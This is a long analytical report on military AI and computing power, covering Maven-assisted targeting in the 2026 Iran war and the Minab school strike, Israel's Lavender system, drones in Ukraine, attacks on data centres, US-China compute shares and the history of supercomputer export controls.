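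Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. At the highest speeds, the air gets so hot that its molecules break apart. Most wind tunnels can reproduce such conditions only very briefly, so engineers rely on computer simulation to study much of the flight.

In April 2021 The Washington Post reported that a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military research institute, was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. The newspaper's sources included former employees of Phytium, the Chinese company that supplied the computer's processors. Phytium designed the processors with American software and had them made in Taiwan. The US government restricted exports to the company the same week.

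This is good evidence that the Chinese military used a supercomputer for missile research, but not that the missiles depended on an especially large one. Russia put its Avangard hypersonic glider into service in December 2019, when it had only a few machines on the TOP500 list. The United States had more than a hundred but no hypersonic glider in service. Flight tests and political priority probably mattered more than the size of the computer.

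### How Maven gets from a picture to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-video project of 2017, brings the military's information about possible targets together on one screen. The software company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals supply the data. By 2024 the American command for the Middle East had connected 179 sources.
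2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and compares it with other information about the same place on a map.
4. The software suggests aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to arrive.
5. An officer chooses one and orders the attack.
6. Drones or satellites film the result.

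Much of the time saved comes from step 3. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data. Step 2 also saves time. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day's images from its satellites.

Maven also includes a language model, which until 2026 was Anthropic's Claude. It can summarise documents, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. Accounts of its role in targeting in Iran differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

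The Pentagon plans to use large computing centres mainly to train AI models, and much smaller machines to run them in battle. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that national centres of at least 100 megawatts would train models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt the models to local conditions, such as the dialects in intercepted calls. Boxes of up to one megawatt, some small enough for a backpack, would go near the fighting. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling and networking, 100 megawatts can run around 70,000 of them, about 5 percent of Colossus 2, and one megawatt can run about 700.

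### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and about 13,000 in 38 days.

It is hard to say how many of those strikes the software made possible. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what the military could do before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, described it as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The military carried out that assault without such a system, so the tenfold figure cannot be right if both comparisons measure the same thing. The first day also drew on target lists that analysts had prepared over many years.

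Claims about speed vary too. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting from days to seconds, but also that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but he didn't explain. One narrower claim is easier to believe. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

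The war also directly linked a commercial data centre to air strikes. In June the Trump administration said in a federal lawsuit that it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran, as Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*. The government was defending Musk's data centre at the time, so it had a reason to stress the centre's military value.

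### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts differ slightly.

The building had belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, Just Security reports. Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake and whether AI contributed.

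- **People missed it.** Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably on a list compiled over decades. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school. The military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets.
- **Commanders ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated alerts to check old intelligence again, and that officials skipped this for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
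- **The systems were not connected.** Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says it never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems did not exchange data.
- **AI contributed.** Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) describes a Pentagon investigation that blamed both old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

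These accounts could all be true. Most likely, people mislabeled the building, nobody removed the label, and the software passed it on. In that case, Palantir's software may have worked as designed and still contributed to the children's deaths. The sources who blame people may also be right that an automatic comparison of old and new pictures would have found the school, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

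A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This fits the building's false label, since an officer who thought it was part of the base would have aimed at it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*).

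Speed alone is a poor excuse for not checking targets carefully. The United States chose when to start the war, and 125 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, spending an hour on each. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian deaths.

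### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel used AI to produce targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its best-known systems are the Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that its analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

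Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, in an investigation published in April 2024, that the army's AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10 percent were mistakes. If that rate applied to a full list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

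The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It did not give an error rate. The 10 percent figure comes from anonymous officers describing an internal check that no outsider has seen, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. The officers said the number of suspects rose or fell with the score they required to count someone as a suspect, and that the software sometimes marked police officers or relatives whose behaviour resembled a militant's. A case from Lebanon raises a different problem. Task & Purpose (2026) summarises a Los Angeles Times report about a 62-year-old former Hezbollah fighter who was doing administrative work to rebuild a village when Israel tracked him with AI and killed him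 with a drone. The software may have identified him correctly, but people still had to decide whether he was a legitimate target.

None of this takes much computing power, since one ordinary server can calculate a score for each of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people.

### Did more targets bring better results?

Cooper, who led the operation and had an interest in calling it a success, said American forces had achieved their objectives in Iran in less than 40 days by weakening its ability to threaten the region. By July, according to Axios's sources, he was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But the war continued, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and very few ships were using the Strait of Hormuz. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him.

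Nick Turse (2026) concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that the United States had met none of its stated goals in the war. John Arquilla, who warned in 1996 that supercomputers would help America's rivals, now argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic bombing failed yet again, even with help from AI. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

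The bombing destroyed a great deal, and nobody knows how the war would have gone with fewer strikes. But finding more targets helps an army only if a shortage of targets is keeping it from its goal. Maven can find a missile launcher faster, but a president can't use it to work out what would make Iran give in. Israel had a similar experience in Gaza, where it struck tens of thousands of targets and Hamas still existed when a ceasefire began two years later.

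### Small processors in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test of what computing adds to a long war between two large armies. Neither side is a leader in AI data centres. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year and that many cost less than $1,000. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment.

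A pilot usually steers such a drone by video over a radio link, which the enemy tries to jam. With a small processor on board, the drone can steer itself for the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software finds the same shape in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who interviewed Ukrainian officials and developers, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Developers may have reported their better results, but even half that improvement would be useful.

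Ukrainian intelligence officers reported in 2025 that they had found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer about the size of a bank card, in Russian drones. The cheapest version costs about $250 and has roughly a sixtieth of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A million of them would equal about 17,000 H100s, or just over 1 percent of Colossus 2. Many drones use far less computing power, and some avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin optical cable.

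Larger computers still help train the software. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video, which developers can use to train models to recognise, for example, a tank from above. But training a model small enough to run on a drone doesn't require a giant data centre, and the video is much harder to get than the chips.

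Cheap drones also make defence expensive. Stanley called it "a losing equation" to fire a missile worth millions at a $20,000 drone. A $3 million missile, for example, costs as much as 150 of those drones.

### Data centres as targets

Iran used its drones to attack computing infrastructure. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, it deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Clancy and Naugle. Debris from a drone that had been shot down damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, and customers in the region lost service. A month later Iran warned that it considered Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia legitimate targets. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, but did not do so.

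Stanley cited the attacks as evidence that America's enemies want to control "the means of AI production". The attacks do not seem to have hindered the American campaign much, and they did more harm to Amazon's local customers than to the air force. Even if American forces hit 1,000 of the 13,000 targets on the first day, they averaged more than 300 a day after that. The military has its own classified networks, and a cloud company can often move work to another region.

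The attacks matter more for a state whose advantage depends on a few very large buildings. Anyone can find the buildings on satellite images, and an attacker can disable one without reaching the chips inside. Most of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or in the open, and a large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace. For the price of Stargate, Iran could in theory buy 1.5 million drones at $20,000 each, and a handful hitting the right equipment might shut the centre down for months.

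Distance protects the largest American sites from most attackers, though less than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several air bases, one over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A foreign state could try the same thing near Memphis, but it would risk war with the United States. That risk is also the weak point in the idea of deterring AI projects by sabotage.

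An owner can reduce the danger by spreading its chips out. This is fairly easy for inference, and Stanley's portable boxes are meant to be easy to move and replace. Training is harder to spread because it needs fast links. A state that had already trained its models could therefore keep fighting with them after losing its biggest data centre, but it might fall behind in training the next models.

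## Who holds the world's computing power, and how long can a lead last?

A few American companies own most of the large data centres that an enemy might want to hit. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All companies in China together had just over 5 percent.

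American companies have several times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, but the best American AI models are only months ahead.

### Counting other people's chips

Owners don't publish full lists of their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and the other suppliers have delivered, mainly from the revenue those companies report. It then divides the chips among the buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with different plausible values and reports the middle result. For Google's own chips, that result is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

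A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI also warns that its ownership figures don't show which country a chip is in, and that a significant minority of chips belong to "Other" owners it cannot name.

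In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a second database, which tracks chips by country instead of by company. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The method relies on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so the records show most of them leaving the island, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The article also reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they were weaker.

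| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Large AI supercomputers in public sources, by location |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | Chips sold, by owner |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips acquired since 2022, by country |

Smuggling explains much of the difference between the two Epoch AI figures for China. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, most likely about 660,000. Adding 660,000 to the roughly one million that Chinese companies bought openly would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8 percent. The 15 percent that Pilz and colleagues found is older, and China's share has fallen since. Their dataset also covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's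 capacity, so a few missing American sites could change the shares a lot.

Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary even more. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang gives a ratio of about seven to one, which matches Epoch AI's October figures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, looked only at the computing power each country would add in 2026. It estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much as China if it banned all exports of AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it let Nvidia sell China a chip called the B30A. One year at 31 to one would not make the overall gap that wide, because a country's total changes more slowly than its yearly purchases.

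The figures for China are all uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known Chinese systems as a minimum, because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to check. One is to count every chip that China could have made, bought or smuggled. The other is to work backwards from how much computing Chinese AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users. If the two estimates were far apart, one of the methods would be missing something big.

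China could hide some chips, but it would struggle to hide a machine on the scale of the largest American ones. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres, including those under construction, were in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

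### Owning, renting, hosting and commanding

Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre from an American cloud provider. The company decides what to run on the chips, but the provider owns them and can cut the company off. The Malaysian government can shut off the electricity or send in the police. The American government has no one in the building, but it can give orders to the provider.

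Arrangements like this are common. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Chinese companies or their customers may therefore be using chips counted as American in the ownership figures.

Rental also matters inside the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 10 to 15 percent of all those running, and rented them mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre and part of Colossus 2 from Elon Musk's company, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips would be counted as Musk's in a ranking by ownership, even though Anthropic uses them.

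The leading developers of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to choose advertisements and videos for people's feeds, run smaller companies' models or serve cloud customers. The leading developers' share may grow quickly, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and their combined share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and such growth would require enormous spending.

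A government's power over computing depends on both the companies based in its country and the machines on its soil. Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the two for dozens of countries in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies hold nine of the AI supply chain positions in the report, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam's companies hold one, and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control.

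Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and American companies own many of those elsewhere. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require these companies to hand over data they store abroad, and the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers'. No company has more than about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but the US government has some legal hold over more than 70 percent of it. This is the most worrying concentration in these figures, although whether the government could take command of the machines would depend on the courts and the companies' staff.

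### Governments' own machines

Governments used to own most of the large supercomputers. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory in Oak Ridge, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 the leading machine was the first Colossus, with 200,000 better chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed.

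The largest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year over this period, while the largest public ones grew 1.9-fold. Over six years, that difference multiplies the companies' lead by about eight. The true public share is probably lower than in the dataset, because government laboratories tend to announce their computers but Google says little about its own.

Secret machines could have the opposite effect. The United States publishes the total budget of its national intelligence programme each year but not the NSA's part of it. The best figure for the agency's budget is about $10.8 billion for 2013, from a document that Edward Snowden leaked and the Washington Post described that year. That figure covers all the agency's spending, including salaries and listening stations. Two later contracts give some idea of what it pays for computing. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year,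 $2 billion agreement to supply the NSA with high-performance computing as a service, and in 2022 the agency confirmed a cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion. Neither figure shows how much the agency spends on code-breaking or on AI.

These sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. According to Brookings, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which is 400 times the yearly value of the Hewlett Packard contract. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even if the NSA spent its whole 2013 budget on AI hardware every year, it would buy only about 1 percent of the world's supply. It could still have the world's best machine for trying encryption keys, since counts of AI chips don't include chips designed for that job.

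Some governments are trying to catch up by working with companies. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia and Oracle would build at a government laboratory in Illinois. It would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI notes that these projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but that companies appear to own most of them too.

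A government that wants a lot of AI computing power quickly will therefore have to rent it from companies or take it from them. This gives the companies some bargaining power that they didn't have over the older weapons laboratories' machines, which the government owned.

### How far ahead are the models?

The United States leads China by much less in finished models than in chips. Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and Brookings says several months or more. The narrowest estimates come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. In May 2023 the best American model scored more than 300 points higher than the best Chinese one. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the lead had shrunk to 39 points, or 2.7 percent, by March 2026.

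The percentage means little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, but the lead in points is easier to interpret. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people prefer a model with a 300-point lead about 85 percent of the time, and one with a 39-point lead about 56 percent of the time.

Arena mostly measures whether people like an answer, and models that people like equally can differ greatly at hard technical work. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control of the Chrome browser in the July tests. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, so a comparison of public models that April would have understated the American lead.

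Open-weight models matter most for how fast a capability spreads, because anyone can copy them. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later it put the average lag at about three months. The British AI Security Institute puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months. These estimates cover different skills, but none of the lags is long by military standards. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is largely the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones.

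### Why the follower keeps catching up and stays behind

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

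Suppose a capability costs $100 million at the start of 2027 and its cost falls 13-fold each year. It would cost $7.7 million after one year, $1 million after about 1.8 years (log 100 ÷ log 13), and about $590,000 after two. A capability that only a large company or a rich state could afford at first would be within reach of a medium-sized business by late 2028.

This is probably too fast if the $100 million pays for training a model, because Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of running one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. Chips also become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training about 3.7-fold a year, so a fall from $100 million to $1 million would take about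 three and a half years. Those who use a model that someone else has released don't have to retrain it.

Falling costs help the leader too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of more efficient methods. More people can afford any given capability (the access effect), and those who already had computing power can do more with it (the performance effect). A laboratory with a hundred times as much computing power as its rival keeps that advantage after both adopt the better method, so it will usually reach the next capability first.

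A rough calculation suggests that a sevenfold advantage in computing power should keep the United States about ten months ahead of China. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's capacity grew at that rate and training methods improved 2.8-fold a year, the models it could train would improve as if its computing power were rising about 9.3-fold a year. China would then need about ten months to make up a sevenfold gap (9.3^t = 7, with t in years). The United States would have advanced too by then, so China would stay just as far behind for as long as the ratio held.

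The result is close to the six to nine months that Wang reports, though this is partly luck, because no laboratory uses all of its country's chips and China's capacity has probably grown more slowly than the world's. Still, the calculation shows how, when capacity grows rapidly, a country can have seven times as many chips as another and be less than a year ahead.

The head start could also get longer if growth in computing power slowed. If computing power stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the sevenfold gap would be worth almost two years. Spending on AI infrastructure at the big American companies has been rising by about 70 percent a year and already equals around 3 percent of American GDP. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, though more slowly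 than during a surge in 2023.

A constant head start matters more for some tasks than for others. Once software can transcribe a phone call accurately, a better model adds little, so a police force that gets the technology a year late loses only a year's use of it. When a hacker faces a defender, or two air forces fight, the better system may win even if both are very good. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the performance effect to matter most where people compete directly.

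They also find it partly reassuring, because if the largest owners reach dangerous capabilities first, a government has only a few companies to watch for early warning. Those companies also have time to prepare defences before the capability spreads, though this helps only if they use the time to do so.

### Copying and stealing

A follower can catch up faster by imitating the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the original. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake because the stronger model has to exist first.

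Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt Chinese distillation of American models and tighten controls on chips, and argues that this could lock in a commanding lead for democracies by 2028. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, criticizes the belief that America can "lock in" its advantage. The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2023, which supports that criticism. The record on chips is mixed, since the American share has been rising.

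Stealing the model itself would be quicker than distillation. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card. The thief would be level with the owner until the owner had a better model, but would not get the data centre or the next model.

In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals both the secret methods and the finished models of American companies, but still lags by three to six months through 2028 because it is short of chips. The scenario rests on assumptions its writers chose and is not evidence, but it shows why a theft that ended the lead in model quality might leave most of the lead in computing power.

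### Turning extra chips into power

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks America's important advantage is its chips rather than its lead of a few months in model quality. If both countries had equally good models, the one with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many copies. It could use the extra copies to develop better models and to do more jobs in the economy and the armed forces.

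The best argument that a lead in computing could last is that chips are physical goods, which nobody can download, and Chinese companies have less money to buy them than American companies do. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of Microsoft's yearly rate. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

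But the American chips are divided among competing companies. China's 10 percent of the world's AI computing power is about the same as the share OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If Beijing could put all of China's chips to work on one project, that project might match any single American laboratory. Parrack lists this as an objection to his own argument. Pooling the chips would be slow and wasteful, because they are in many places, come from different makers and are already in use for other work. Washington might also pool American chips in an emergency, and there are far more of them.

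The copies would also have to be good at something useful. The American air campaign against Iran suggests that nine times as many AI analysts won't find nine times as many worthwhile targets. They might make a bigger difference in research if most of it can be done on a computer, but they would make slower progress on weapons that need factories and flight tests.

### Does wide use matter more than being first?

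Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that inventing a technology matters less to national power than spreading it through the whole economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. American universities had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply these methods. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

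If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model in 2027 may not be the most powerful in 2050. Having the most engineers, hospitals and factories that can use a decent model would matter more. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a similar Chinese strategy. Chinese companies release their models openly and charge little, so that many people use and help improve them. The commission thinks computing power keeps American models narrowly ahead in capability.

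Wide use also requires chips, however. A country cannot put an AI assistant in every office without the computing power to run them all. If Ding's theory is right, China's shortage would still do harm, but through years of slower adoption rather than a few months' delay in the best model. More efficient methods would reduce that harm too.

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same idea to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They use the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces widely but after a long delay, and that armies backed by a strong industrial base gain the most. Their argument casts serious doubt on the idea that an army would conquer its rivals with a lead of less than a year. But electricity could not do research or write its own instructions, so AI might spread faster.

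The theory is least useful for understanding covert work. A hacking unit of a few hundred people can start using a new model within days, without retraining an army or waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A six-month lead may therefore be long enough to break into a rival's networks and leave a way to return.

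## Have export controls kept supercomputers from rivals?

Governments that lead in computing have often tried to stay ahead by blocking sales of their best machines to rivals. The record of these export controls helps show whether a few countries can keep computing power to themselves. The controls also give some idea of how much governments value that power, since each blocked sale loses their own companies money. Export controls have usually delayed rivals by a few years, but they have rarely stopped a determined government from doing a particular military job.

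### The Cold War embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and later China. CoCom had no treaty, but its members, eventually 17, met in Paris to agree on a list of restricted goods, and any of them could veto an exception. The United States also blocked some sales on its own. In 1977 the Carter administration stopped Control Data from selling the Soviet Union a Cyber 76 computer that was supposedly for weather forecasting.

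Some computers reached rivals despite export controls, and others nearly did. In November 1983, West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that a dealer was sending to the Soviet Union through South Africa.

By the early 1990s, according to Goodman, Levin and colleagues in *High-Performance Computing*, Russian factories still couldn't reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western makers were putting well over a million on a chip. Intel had sold a chip with about 29,000 transistors in 1978 and one with a million in 1989, so the Russians were more than ten years behind.

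CoCom was only part of the reason Soviet computers were slow. Goodman and colleagues, who came from both countries, also blamed the cumbersome Soviet political and economic system. Slow computers didn't keep the Soviet Union from building a huge nuclear arsenal. The Russian co-authors thought that clever algorithms had made up for slow machines in the most important work. One of them, Ivan Sofronov, was partly judging his own field, because he ran computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a laboratory that designed Soviet nuclear weapons. But the fact that the bombs worked gives their view some support.

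The embargo covered the sale of computers but did not settle who could use one inside the United States. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation was paying for supercomputers at several American universities, and the Defense Department wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off them. The universities objected to policing their users. A supercomputer's owner can cut off a visitor's access at any time, but the visitor can still take home results, which may be all a weapons designer needs. Cloud computing has since revived the dispute.

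### When is a control worth having?

After CoCom closed in March 1994, the United States had to decide what to keep restricting. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, proposed that a control makes sense only if some important military use needs more computing power than rivals can already get. If a rival can build a fast enough machine or buy one elsewhere, refusing the sale only hurts the seller.

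The rules of the time measured speed in theoretical operations per second, an older measure related to FLOP/s. According to the study, machines capable of 4 to 5 billion operations per second were already too common to control, and this threshold would rise to 7 billion by 1997. Many American military programs needed about 7 billion, or 10 billion and more. Some therefore needed machines that could still be controlled, but perhaps not for long. In 1998 Congress's auditors criticised the study for offering little evidence that such machines were uncontrollable, and for not examining what rival countries could do with them.

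President Clinton approved new limits on supercomputer exports in October 1995. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea could buy no supercomputers, while Western Europe and Japan could buy any. Russia and China were among the countries that could buy machines of up to 2 billion operations per second freely, and faster ones with a licence. Arquilla, who warned about these sales a few months later, listed the speeds that various military jobs required. Sensors and image analysis needed 1 to 8 billion operations per second, advanced submarine detection 8 to 20 billion, and the design of new armour up to 21 billion.

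The table compares his list with the speeds that military buyers in Russia and China could get without a licence. Sales for use in nuclear weapons or missiles needed a licence even at lower speeds.

| Change announced | Limit, in operations per second | Jobs on Arquilla's list within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2 billion | Some sensors and image analysis |
| July 1999 | 6.5 billion | Most sensors and image analysis |
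| August 2000 | 28 billion | All of them |
| January 2001 | 85 billion | All of them |
| January 2002 | 190 billion | All of them |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 11 months. In less than five years, the US government had stopped requiring a licence for a machine fast enough to do every job on the list.

#### How cheap processors beat the limits

Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary chips kept reaching it. Goodman and colleagues explained that such chips were hard to control because manufacturers made them in batches of 100,000 or more, shops sold them far outside the CoCom countries, and tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase. The transputer, a British processor designed to link easily to others like it, had sold over a million units. A few hundred of them could in theory do several hundred million calculations a second, when American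 rules defined a supercomputer as any machine that could do more than 195 million. India was already building its own machines from them.

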